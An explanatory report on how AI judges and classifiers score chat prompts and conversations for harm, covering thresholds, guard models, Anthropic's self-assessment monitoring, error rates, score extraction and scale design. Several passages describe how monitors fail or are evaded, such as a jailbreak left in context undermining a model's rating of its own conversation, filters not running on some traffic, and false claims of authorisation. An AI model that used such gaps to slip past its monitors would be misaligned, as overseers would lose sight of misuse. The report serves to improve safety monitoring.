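# Scoring user prompts for harm with AI judges, with and without stated reasons

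## How AI judges monitor conversations in deployed systems

Companies that run AI chat systems forbid some uses, such as writing malware or planning violence, and check conversations for users who try anyway. Staff cannot check all the conversations by hand. Anthropic reports in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that the automated checks on its Claude models handle trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Companies therefore use language models, the same kind of system that writes the answers, to read the conversations first.

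A judge is a language model that rates a prompt, a response or a whole conversation against a policy, the written rules on what counts as a violation. The rating is often a harmfulness score, a number for how harmful the text is, how likely it is to break the policy, or how urgently a person should look at it. When the score reaches a threshold that the company has set, the system acts and the text is flagged. Text is also flagged if the judge simply labels it harmful. Human reviewers read flagged conversations and decide what to do about them. Companies usually call a judge a "classifier" in their documents.

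### From a prompt to an action

In an invented example, a user asks a chat assistant how many tablets of a common painkiller would be dangerous for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. The user could be the parent of a teenager who has just swallowed a handful, a nursing student, or someone thinking about suicide, and nothing in the question indicates which.

Engineers first have to choose what text the judge sees. A judge that sees only the prompt can rate it before the assistant starts writing, but it has only the question to go on. A judge that also sees the response can rate what the assistant disclosed, and can distinguish an answer that gives only a number of tablets from one that adds a poison line's telephone number. The whole conversation would help most in this example, because the judge would learn more from a remark ten messages earlier about an empty packet and a fourteen-year-old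 than from more reasoning about the question. But long conversations take more computation to process, and a separate judge that starts afresh after every message has to reprocess the whole conversation each time.

A more basic choice is which traffic to judge, since even a good judge has no effect on text it never receives. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The judges meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026.

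Suppose the painkiller question reaches a judge, which gives it a 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The system flags the question if the threshold is 5 and does nothing if it is 7. People at the company set the threshold, perhaps months earlier and with quite different questions in mind.

Responses to flagged text vary widely. Anthropic can change Claude's answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that Claude receives along with the user's messages. In what it calls a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer altogether. It also looks at patterns of violations across an account, which can lead to a warning or, if they are severe, to the closing of the account. A flag can also put a conversation in a queue for a reviewer. Some responses are much milder. Anthropic's page on user well-being describes a small model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai for signs of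 suicide or self-harm, including in fictional scenarios. When it finds them, a banner points the user to trained professionals, helplines and local services.

The action a score triggers matters as much as the score itself. In the painkiller example, a needless banner takes the frightened parent a second to read, but a needless refusal could withhold the one fact they urgently needed. The same 6 out of 10 might therefore justify a banner but not a block, and a company that uses one threshold for both has probably set it wrong for one of them.

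Some vendors' products separate detecting a problem from acting on it. Cloudflare's *Define security protections*, a guide for the web-security company's customers, describes a process in which customers turn on detection, check the logs to confirm that it identifies the expected traffic, and only then write a rule that logs, challenges, blocks or slows down requests. The judge's output is one field in a record, and the customer decides how to use it.

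### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge to set up is a general-purpose language model. Engineers prompt it with the policy and the conversation and ask for a rating. If the policy changes, they edit the prompt. However, this method uses a lot of compute, since a large model has to process the policy and the full conversation for every rating.

A guard model is a judge trained specifically to sort text into safe and unsafe, often with a category of harm. In *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, Radwan and Deschamps describe how Cloudflare uses Llama Guard 3, a well-known guard model built on the Llama language models. It labels each prompt "safe" or "unsafe" and names a category from a default list of 13, which includes hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Cloudflare chose it over lists of forbidden words, which users easily get around and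 which ignore context. Radwan and Deschamps also note that because the model's training data ends at a fixed date, it may misjudge prompts about elections or defamation that depend on later events.

A guard model of this sort may return a label without showing a score. For example, it might label the painkiller question "unsafe, self-harm", and the customer could not tell whether the case was borderline or flagrant.

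The remaining kind of judge is the model that had the conversation. After the model answers the user, the system asks it to rate the exchange. This avoids a second reading of the text, but it means the model is checking its own work.

Companies combine different types of AI judges. Anthropic says that its classifiers are Claude models, some prompted and some fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task), and that it can run several at once on a single conversation, each to detect a different harm.

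### Blocking at once and reviewing later

A judge that blocks has to finish before the user gets the answer. Cloudflare's firewall sits in front of the customer's own model and sends each prompt to several detectors in parallel, so the total delay is that of the slowest detector. Radwan and Deschamps set a hard limit of two seconds. If Llama Guard has not finished by then, the firewall uses whatever results it has. This is sensible for a busy website, but it means that under load some prompts go through without a verdict from Llama Guard.

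Mistakes in live blocking affect users immediately. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, runs alongside separate classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a rival). Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* says, quoting the company, that when one of these classifiers detects a request in its area, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model, though the same question later got a normal answer. The mistake harmed nobody, but it could reasonably make a user wonder what other harmless questions the classifiers flag.

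Reviewing conversations later cannot stop misuse as it happens, but it allows more time and can cover many conversations at once. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic, describes one such method for "computer use", a feature from October 2024 that lets Claude carry out tasks on a computer. A model summarises each interaction, and a further pass analyses the summaries together. The paper presents the method as early research with room to improve. Anthropic uses it to find misuse that is visible only across many interactions, such as an automated influence operation in which each post looks harmless.

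If the user asking the painkiller question is in danger tonight, the banner is the better tool, because a flag that a reviewer opens tomorrow morning is of little use. Later review suits repeated misuse by the same people, since the company can still respond to their future conversations.

### Counting the errors

Evaluating a judge requires knowing whether each conversation was harmful and whether the judge flagged it. The made-up counts below describe 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful.

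| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 78 | 22 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 177 | 9,823 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the judge flags, 78 out of 100, or 78%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 78 out of 177, or about 44%.

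In the table, more than half of the flags are wrong even though the false-positive rate is only 1%, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. People often misread that rate as meaning that one flag in a hundred is wrong. The share of wrong flags grows as harm becomes rarer. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 22 harmful conversations that were missed, but it would also add to the 99 false flags.

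Precision is also easier to estimate in practice than recall. Reviewers already check the flagged conversations, so they can estimate precision by counting how often a flag is right. They never see the 22 harmful conversations that the judge missed. To estimate recall, the company has to search the 9,823 conversations that the judge let through, of which about one in 450 is harmful, and it needs a reliable way to recognise the harmful ones.

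### Anthropic's self-assessment

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes the most detailed public example of a self-judging system, in which Anthropic has Claude rate its own conversations for misuse. According to Business Today, the system has run since June on a large portion of Claude's traffic, and every Claude model since Fable 5 supports it.

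After Claude answers the user as usual, the system appends a short instruction to the conversation. Zhang and colleagues give the example "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude responds with a five-part assessment. It marks the request as potentially harmful or not, names the type of harm, gives a priority score for how soon a person should review the conversation, records any refusal, and adds one sentence of explanation. In the invented painkiller example, the assessment might be "potentially harmful; self-harm; low priority; not refused", followed by a sentence noting that the user asked for a dangerous dose and gave no reason. The user doesn't see this exchange. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, explains that the exchange also stays out of the later conversation.

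The number in this design is a priority for review, not a degree or probability of harm, so a reviewer would be wrong to read it as "the model is 80% sure."

Zhang and colleagues stress that the method adds little computation. As a language model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. A separate judge starts with an empty cache and has to process the entire conversation again. Claude has just written its answer, so its cache already holds these results, and it only has to process the short instruction and generate "a few output tokens".

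The exact number of tokens is unclear. 凤凰网 gives a figure of about ten, which is enough for four coded fields but not for a sentence of explanation as well, since ten tokens come to only seven or eight English words. Perhaps the count leaves the sentence out, or perhaps Claude writes the sentence only for some conversations, such as those it has marked as harmful. Business Today says that an assessment "can include" the reason, which fits the second possibility but is weak evidence for it. The order of the output is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues list the explanation last, but a list in a blog post need not follow the order of the output. The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, so a sentence that comes after the priority score cannot have helped to produce that score.

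凤凰网 gives the fullest press description of the training, which it says had two stages. In the supervised stage, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, used the complete safety rules to write example assessments, and Claude learned to produce assessments of the same form. This kind of training moves a model's output closer to the example text by reducing a measure of error called the loss. Anthropic computed the loss on the assessment alone, leaving out the user's harmful messages and Claude's ordinary reply, so that Claude would learn to assess misuse without picking up bad habits from the conversations.

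The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives grades for them and shifts towards whatever earned the higher grades. 凤凰网 lists six graded items:

- whether the output had the correct format
- whether it correctly marked a violation
- whether the category was right
- whether the subcategory was right
- whether it correctly recorded a refusal
- how close the priority score came to the teacher's

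The list does not include the explanation, which is the sentence a human reviewer would find easiest to read. If the list is complete, this stage directly trained every other part of the assessment, and the quality of the explanation must come from the teacher's examples or from Claude's general ability. The last item on the list graded Claude's priority score by how well it agreed with the teacher's, so any quirks in how the teacher scores priority would tend to carry over to Claude.

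Self-assessment does not block requests. Business Today describes it as passive monitoring for offline review, with Anthropic's existing real-time safeguards still responsible for stopping harmful requests, and adds that Anthropic may retain flagged conversations for investigation. 凤凰网 explains that a live block immediately shows an attacker which sentence triggered it, so the attacker can rephrase until something works, while passive monitoring gives no such signal. Each night the system groups the day's flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-risk flags that day go to the safety team.

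Because flags are grouped by account each night, errors that share a cause matter more than isolated ones. If Claude mistakenly flags one painkiller question, a person will probably never see it, because it is the only flag in its account. But a company that runs a poison-advice service on Claude would send dozens of such questions a day from one account, and if Claude rated them as urgent, the nightly grouping would deliver all the errors together. Averages over all traffic are a poor guide to how the system treats a customer like that.

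Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Fable 5 flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures are measured against a stronger prompted classifier, so the 78% is the share of the classifier's flags that Claude also flagged, not the share of all misuse. It equals recall only to the extent that the classifier is right. A harmful conversation that both judges miss isn't counted as a miss, and one that Claude flags but the classifier passes would count as a false positive. The comparison is still reasonable, since nobody has a perfect list of the harmful conversations in real traffic. The higher figure for high-priority conversations is reassuring because it suggests that the misses are mostly less urgent cases.

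Some evidence does not depend on the standard used to measure the system. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. 凤凰网 reports two cases. One API customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. In September 2026, the flags led to a group that was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate investment scams built on fake relationships. These cases show that the system can catch serious misuse, but not how much it misses.

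The post also claims that self-assessment improves as models do. The effect looks large in the figures in 凤凰网, where recall was about 16% for the smallest of four models and 96% for the largest, with the false-positive rate held at 1%. Anthropic also tried removing all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, and recall on the missing kind of harm hardly fell. If that holds up, it is an advantage over a judge that knows only the categories it was trained on, because new kinds of misuse can appear before the training data is updated.

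The standing objection to this approach is that the judge is not independent of the model it monitors. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, grants that small moderation models often fail because they cannot follow context, but notes that they are isolated from whatever the user did to the main model. Suppose a user gets past Claude's training with a jailbreak, a prompt designed for that purpose, perhaps by persuading it to play a character with no scruples. The same model then has to rate the conversation with the jailbreak still in its context. For this to work, the appended instruction must overcome the jailbreak's effect.

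O'Shei argues this but does not test it. The 94% figure is some evidence against it, but weaker than it looks, because the potentially harmful conversations include many that Claude refused. Claude had evidently already recognised the problem in those, so flagging them should be easy. The worry is about the conversations in which Claude complied. Recall for those alone would be a much better test than overall recall, and the refusal field would make it simple to compute. Until then, it is prudent to follow O'Shei's advice to businesses, which is to use the model's own assessment for subtle misuse spread over many messages and to keep separate controls that the model's own reasoning cannot override. Anthropic's practice is similar. Zhang and colleagues describe self-assessment as an additional layer, and they use what it finds to improve the company's other classifiers.

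## What the number stands for and how a judge produces it

A score of 6 out of 10 for the painkiller question could measure at least four things, all of which people call a harmfulness score. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. The probability of a breach is how likely the text is to break the policy. Confidence is how sure the judge is of the label it has chosen, whether "safe" or "unsafe". Priority is how soon a reviewer should look at the conversation.

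An overdose of a common painkiller can kill, so the severity is high. But most people who ask about a dangerous dose probably have a good reason, and a sensible policy would let the assistant answer them, so the probability of a breach is low. The table gives invented values for this question and for a second prompt, in which a user wants help writing a cruel joke about a colleague's weight.

| | Painkiller question | Cruel joke |
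|---|---|---|
| Severity | 9 out of 10 | 2 out of 10 |
| Probability of a breach | 10% | 90% |
| Confidence in the label | 90% ("safe") | 90% ("unsafe") |
| Priority for review | 7 out of 10 | 1 out of 10 |

Confidence is the easiest of these to misread. With only two labels, it is the larger of the probability of "safe" and the probability of "unsafe", so a prompt with a 10% probability of being unsafe and one with a 90% probability both get 90% confidence. Sorting conversations by confidence would therefore put the clearest violations next to the clearest non-violations.

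Priority depends partly on facts outside the text. The painkiller question deserves a quick look if it comes from a lone user of a consumer app at two in the morning, but barely needs one if it comes from a poison-advice service. Moderation API (2025), a vendor of moderation software, recommends an action to customers based mainly on a severity score and the author's status, such as whether the author is suspended. It reports the probability for each policy separately.

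Google also separates severity from probability. Its *Safety and content filters* describes filters that score each response from a Gemini model from 0 to 1 on both, in each category of harm. In one sample output, a response scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content and 0.43 for its severity. Some Google products let customers block on probability alone or on both scores, but the Gemini API blocks on probability only. *Safety settings* illustrates the consequence with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, though many people would consider the second more severe.

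Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates content from 0 to 7 for severity, which Microsoft's *Harm categories* defines by the consequences of showing the content. A message that describes thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice is at level 3, and a how-to guide to suicide is at level 6. That order makes sense for deciding what to publish but would be bad for a review queue, because a system can block the guide and leave its review for later, while the person who wrote the message may need help now. Yet Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2023), which announced the service, presents severity scores as a way to prioritise what moderators review.

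### What OpenAI's category scores mean

OpenAI's free moderation tool gives a text a score between 0 and 1 in each of 13 categories, and OpenAI has described these scores in three different ways. A forum thread, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, preserves an older definition of the score as the model's confidence that the input violates OpenAI's policy, with a warning not to interpret the scores as probabilities. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) then introduced a model whose scores were meant to represent the probability of a policy violation more accurately. The current guide, OpenAI's *Moderation*, again describes the score as confidence, but confidence that the input contains content in the category.

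Text can contain content in a harm category without breaking a policy. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. The category for self-harm instructions covers text that encourages self-harm or gives advice on how to do it. Read literally, this definition excludes a user who only asks about a dose, so the painkiller question should score low in that category, and the assistant's answer might score higher.

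None of the three definitions makes the score a measure of severity, but developers can easily mistake it for one. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer asks whether 50% in the sexual category means pornography or a woman in a short skirt, which treats the score as a scale of explicitness. The developer also reports that the tool flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35. This suggests that the tool's threshold for violence is well below 0.5, but the output doesn't show the exact value.

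OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, which measures how well the scores rank harmful texts above harmless ones. The values run from 0.64 for threatening harassment to 0.95 for sexual content. Halving every score would leave these values unchanged, so they can't show whether about a third of the texts that score 0.35 for violence are violent. Developers can reasonably use the scores to rank texts within a category. To read the scores as probabilities, they would need to check them on labelled examples, and again after upgrades, since OpenAI warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

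### Getting a number out of a language model

Before a judge writes its score, it computes a raw value, called a logit, for every token it could write next. It then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability may be split among "6", "7" and other tokens.

The simplest method is to use the digit the judge writes. If the system always picks the most likely token, this digit is the mode of the distribution, the k with the largest p(k). A judge that puts 95% of its probability on 2 and one that puts 45% there can both write 2. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main source of inconsistent scores.

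A guard model writes a word, and the probability of that word can serve as the score. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the logits of the two labels, ignore every other token and compute

P(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s),

where u is the logit of "unsafe" and s is the logit of "safe". If u is 3 and s is 1, the result is about 0.88. A company that runs Llama Guard 3 itself can use this to recover the score behind the bare label. But the result is the probability that the model will write a certain word, and it equals the probability of a breach only if the model is well calibrated. The scores also tend to be extreme. For several guard models, including Llama Guard 3, Liu, Huang and colleagues found that most predictions had a confidence between 90% and 100%, which leaves little room to distinguish borderline cases.

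For a judge that writes digits, the counterpart is the expected value, which weights each digit by its probability:

score = Σ k × p(k).

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared this mean with the mode. Four judges, prompted in several ways, scored pairs of answers for which the better one was already known. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 without writing out its reasoning, switching from the mode to the mean raised its accuracy on the larger benchmark from 84% to 88%. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 72% to 79%. The gains on the benchmark's safety questions were smaller, about one point for GPT-4o and three for Llama.

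Ties counted as half right, so some of the mean's advantage over the mode comes from breaking them. The mode gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama. A moderation system compares each prompt with a fixed threshold, so it has less need to break ties, and the study is only indirect evidence that the mean is better for moderation.

Some providers don't let customers see token probabilities. Their customers can instead run the judge several times with some randomness and average the digits it writes. If the sampling follows the same probabilities, this average approaches the expected value as the number of runs grows, but each run requires another call to the judge.

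### One prompt with two readings

Suppose a judge rates the painkiller question on a scale from 1 to 9 and assigns a probability of 0.45 to a score of 2, 0.40 to 7 and 0.15 to 8. A 2 would be appropriate if the user were a worried parent or a nursing student, and a 7 or 8 if the user were thinking about suicide. The system flags prompts that score 5 or more.

The most likely digit is 2. The mean is 2 × 0.45 + 7 × 0.40 + 8 × 0.15 = 4.9. The median is the first digit at which the running total of probability reaches one half. The total is 0.45 at 2 and 0.85 at 7, so the median is 7.

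| Extraction rule | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely digit | 2 | No |
| Mean | 4.9 | No |
| Mean, rounded | 5 | Yes |
| Median | 7 | Yes |
| One random sample | 2, 7 or 8 | 55% of the time |
| Mean of ten samples | usually between 4 and 6 | About half the time |

The prompt, the judge and the threshold are the same in every row, so the extraction rule alone determines whether the system flags the prompt. The rule can be easy to overlook because it may be a single line of code that nobody considers part of the policy. Taking more samples helps only slowly, and even the mean of a hundred samples would reach 5 about one time in three.

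A score of 4.9 also looks like a mild concern, although the judge put no probability on 4, 5 or 6. A judge with 0.9 on 5 and 0.1 on 4 would have the same mean, and "mild concern" would then be accurate. The two cases call for different responses. If the judge is split between a parent and a person in danger, the system should look for more information, perhaps earlier in the conversation, or have the assistant ask what has happened. No single number shows that split, whichever rule produces it. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that compressing a score distribution into one number loses information about uncertainty and disagreement.

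A company could keep more of the distribution. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which audits judges used in research on AI and occupations, recommends reporting the full distribution of scores and how often they cross each of several thresholds. A company can do the same for a single prompt. Here the probability that the score reaches the threshold is 55% for any threshold from 3 to 7, 15% for 8 and zero for 9.

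A company that must use one number and worries more about missed cases than false flags can choose a cautious rule. Wang and colleagues tested a risk-averse mean, which subtracts a measure of how far the scores spread below the mean, and found it slightly more accurate than the plain mean in most of their comparisons without written reasoning. On a harm scale the high scores are the bad ones, so the equivalent rule would add the spread above the mean. For the painkiller question, this raises the score from 4.9 to about 6.7, well over the threshold.

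### Adding up several criteria

Some systems ask the judge for several scores and combine them. LiteLLM, a gateway that companies place between their applications and the language models they use, offers a check of this kind. According to LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, the customer writes the criteria and gives them weights that add up to 100. When the check runs on prompts, the judge assesses the user's latest turn, with earlier messages as context. For each criterion it returns a score from 0 to 100, its reasoning and a pass or fail, along with the weighted overall score:

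overall score = Σ (weight × score) / 100.

If the overall score is below the threshold (80 by default), LiteLLM either blocks the request or only logs the result. If the judge call fails or its answer is unreadable, LiteLLM lets the text through.

Higher scores on this scale mean less harmful prompts, the opposite of a harmfulness score. An engineer who replaced a judge that scores harmfulness with this one and forgot to reverse the comparison would block harmless prompts and let harmful ones through.

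A weighted total also lets good scores make up for a bad one. Suppose a customer gives a weight of 40 to "contains no abuse", 40 to "asks for no help with a crime" and 20 to "shows no sign of self-harm". A user asks the painkiller question and adds that they are tired of living. The judge scores the request 100, 100 and 10, for an overall score of 40 + 40 + 2 = 82, so the request passes even though the judge detected the danger. Acting on the worst score would be safer for criteria like these. The customer could give each serious criterion its own check or use the separate scores that LiteLLM records.

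### Whether the steps are equal

Every mean in this section treats the steps on the scale as equal. They are equal on an interval scale such as Celsius, where going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as going from 20 to 30. An ordinal scale gives only the order, like finishing positions in a race. Microsoft's severity levels are ordinal. A self-harm guide ranks above a distressed plea for help, but scores of 6 and 3 don't mean the guide is twice as bad.

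Unequal steps between scores can reverse a comparison of means. The painkiller question has a mean of 4.9, and a prompt that always scores 5 has a mean of 5, so the second prompt appears slightly more harmful. If a 7 stands for 10 units of harm and an 8 for 20, while the lower scores stay as they are, the order of the scores is unchanged, but the painkiller question's mean becomes 0.9 + 4 + 3 = 7.9, which makes it clearly the more harmful prompt. The order of the medians is the same in both cases.

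*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on statistics in human-computer interaction research, reports that researchers largely agree that single ratings on ordinal scales should not be analyzed with methods that assume equal steps between scale points. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the criticism to AI leaderboards, where treating ordinal scores as interval data can put estimated effects in the wrong order, and collecting more data doesn't fix the error.

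Statisticians have models that avoid this assumption. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses one from educational testing, in which the judge forms an impression on a continuous line and reports the band it falls into. The probability of a score of k or higher is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k))).

In a harm rating, θ would be the text's underlying harmfulness, β_k the cut point for score k, and α how sharply the judge separates texts. When θ equals β_k, the probability is one half. The cut points don't have to be evenly spaced, so a judge might need much stronger evidence to go from 6 to 7 than from 7 to 8.

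Despite this problem, the mean did better than the mode in Wang and colleagues' tests, so it is still a useful way to rank texts. But it is risky to choose a threshold from what the numbers seem to mean, such as 5 because it is the middle of the scale. It is safer to read real conversations that score just above and just below a proposed threshold and check that it separates them correctly.

### Coarse and fine scales

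Judges often use only a few of the points on a scale, so adding more points may not give more detail. When Wang and colleagues replaced their 9-point scale with a 99-point one, the share of pairs that tied on GPT-4o's most likely score rose from 17% to 20%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 35% to 24%, which is still high for a 99-point scale.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an extreme case. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar exam essays on a scale with half-point steps, and all 15 of its scores in one comparison were either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written justifications were coherent, so the paper attributes this to how the model used the scale rather than to its legal reasoning. The peaks at 2 and 7 in the two-readings example could also come from a judge's tendency to give certain scores. The company could test this by checking whether the same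 judge also splits between 2 and 7 on prompts with only one plausible meaning.

Where judges' scores cluster on the scale varies by setting. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges of answer quality gave scores near the top, while *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided the extremes. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate responses to attempts to obtain harmful content. With a prompt that used a 0–10 scale, the scores clustered at 0 and 10, so the judge was nearly giving yes-or-no answers. Moving the cutoff hardly changed the share of attempts that counted as successful, which stayed between 5.6% and 6.2%. With another prompt that used a 1–5 scale, the share was 4.6% at a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

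The largest direct comparison of AI judges with people in this report supports using a short scoring range. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores match exactly.

| Scale | Agreement, all items | Agreement, toxicity items |
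|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.862 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.832 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.834 |

The differences are small, only 25 of the items concerned toxicity, and the 0 to 10 scale did best on one of the six benchmarks. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so they could make fine distinctions even between 0 and 5. The study therefore tests the range of the numbers more than the number of steps, and doesn't show that coarse scales work better than fine ones.

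The choice of numerals can matter even when the number of points stays the same. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared judges' toxicity ratings with human ratings on two seven-point scales, 1 to 7 and −3 to 3. The judges' ratings averaged more than 0.2 points above or below the human ratings for 20% of the judge designs on the first scale and 73% on the second. Perhaps the models don't treat a negative score as "slightly toxic", since zero looks like the natural score for harmless text.

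Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, found that a scale's design affects scores most in tasks that require more judgement, and that larger and stronger models are generally less sensitive to that design. Liu, James and colleagues found that the best range for a scale varied with the judge and the dataset. These results are a reason for the company to test a scale on its own policy and traffic, and to test it again when the judge model changes.

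Evidently AI's *F.A.Q on LLM judges* (2025), from a company that sells evaluation tools, advises against scales such as 1 to 10 and recommends two or a few clearly defined categories. For the painkiller question, these might be "ordinary safety question", "possible risk to the user" and "seeks to harm someone else". A reviewer could act on any of those more easily than on a 6. But a company with three categories can't adjust a threshold in small steps. If too many conversations fall into the middle category, it has to rewrite the definitions or rank the conversations some other way.

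## What counts as harmful: topic, intent, policy breach or likely damage

When people ask a judge for a harm score, such as a severity of 9 or a probability of 10%, they may want it to measure any of four things. Topic is the subject of the text, such as poisons, weapons or hacking. Intent is what the user means to do with the answer. A policy breach is a violation of the company's written rules. Likely damage is the harm that answering would probably cause, which depends on both how bad the outcome would be and how often it would happen.

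Companies use more than one of these definitions of harm. In its account of Claude's safeguards, Anthropic describes testing for policy breaches by checking whether Claude adheres to its Usage Policy. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) instead defines a safety evaluation by likely damage, meaning whether the model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. The two approaches give the same results only if the policy forbids the damaging answers and permits the rest.

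### Some hard cases

The answers in this table are judgements that a reasonable reviewer might make, and another reviewer could dispute several of them.

| Case | Dangerous topic? | Harmful intent? | Policy breach? | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse asks the painkiller question | Yes | No | No | Very low |
| A worried parent asks it | Yes | No | No | Low, and a refusal could do more |
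| A person in crisis asks it | Yes | Perhaps, towards themselves | Depends on the answer | High |
| A novelist wants a speech for a villain who poisons people | Yes | No | Only if it includes usable instructions | Low |
| A teacher quotes a slur and asks what it means | Yes | No | No | Very low |
| A security tester wants code to break into a client's server | Yes | No, if the claim is true | Depends on what proof the policy requires | High if the claim is false |
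| A user builds up to a scam through innocent questions | Not at first | Yes | Only when taken together | High |

A judge that sees only the prompt has to give the same score to a nurse, a parent and a person in crisis who send the same question, so the best it can do is rate the average damage across everyone who sends it. If 990 out of 1,000 senders have an ordinary reason and 10 are in danger, a low score is about right on average but far too low for those 10.

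A user in crisis may urgently need help without breaking any rule. A policy can forbid the assistant from encouraging self-harm, but it makes no sense to forbid a user from feeling suicidal.

A novelist's fictional frame changes the intent but does little to reduce the likely damage, because a working recipe for poison is as dangerous in a novel as anywhere else. A judge scoring likely damage should therefore look for steps that would work, and should pass a menacing speech that contains none.

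A prompt can use a slur to insult someone, as a bully might, or mention it in order to discuss it, as a teacher might. A list of forbidden words flags both prompts, and so does an AI judge that scores mostly by vocabulary.

The security tester's claim is hard to check because a criminal can type the same sentence. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* lists false claims of authorisation among the ways users hide harmful intent. A judge of intent has to guess whether the claim is true. A company could avoid the guess by writing a rule, for example that customers must register as security testers before the assistant will help with such code. The judge would then rate only whether the request breaks the rule.

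Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a harmful sequence as a romance scam in which the user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question might seem harmless on its own, and only the whole conversation suggests that the user is looking for vulnerable people to target. Anthropic therefore recommends evaluating the complete conversation and failing the model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

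### Why a prompt is only indirect evidence

Most prompts can do damage only if the assistant answers, the answer is of some use, and the user acts on it. A judge that reads only the prompt has to predict all three.

The likely damage of a prompt depends on which assistant receives it. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent will probably do little damage if the assistant reliably refuses such requests, but it could be disastrous if the model has no safety training. The user's intent is the same in both cases. A company deciding which accounts to investigate should consider the attempt even when the assistant refused, while a company measuring how much harm its product does should consider mainly the answers.

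Some prompts are more direct evidence of harm. A user who writes that they have just swallowed thirty tablets is in danger whatever the assistant replies, and a message that threatens a named person may already be a crime.

Researchers mostly test harm judges on responses, where it is easier to establish what information the assistant provided. Their results also apply to scoring prompts when a judge could make the same mistake there, such as rating the topic when the company wanted a rating of the likely damage.

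### Construct validity

Harmfulness is what social scientists call a construct, a quality that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test provides evidence about the construct it is meant to measure, as Bean, Hafner and colleagues explain in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*. They reviewed more than 400 AI benchmarks and found that about half of the papers did not clearly define what they intended to measure.

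Research on harmful output also often fails to define harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means trying to get harmful output from a model. Only five papers developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Another 18 left the definition to the model that did the judging.

Evidence for construct validity comes in several kinds, and a harm score can do well on one and badly on another.

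**Content validity** is whether a measure covers every part of the concept it is meant to measure. OpenAI's moderation tool has no category for misinformation. When Wan and colleagues tested it on responses to harmful requests, it missed 35 responses that their annotator had labelled harmful, and 23 of those answered requests for misinformation such as fake news. A low score means the tool found little sign of the harms on its list, so a company worried about fake news would need another judge.

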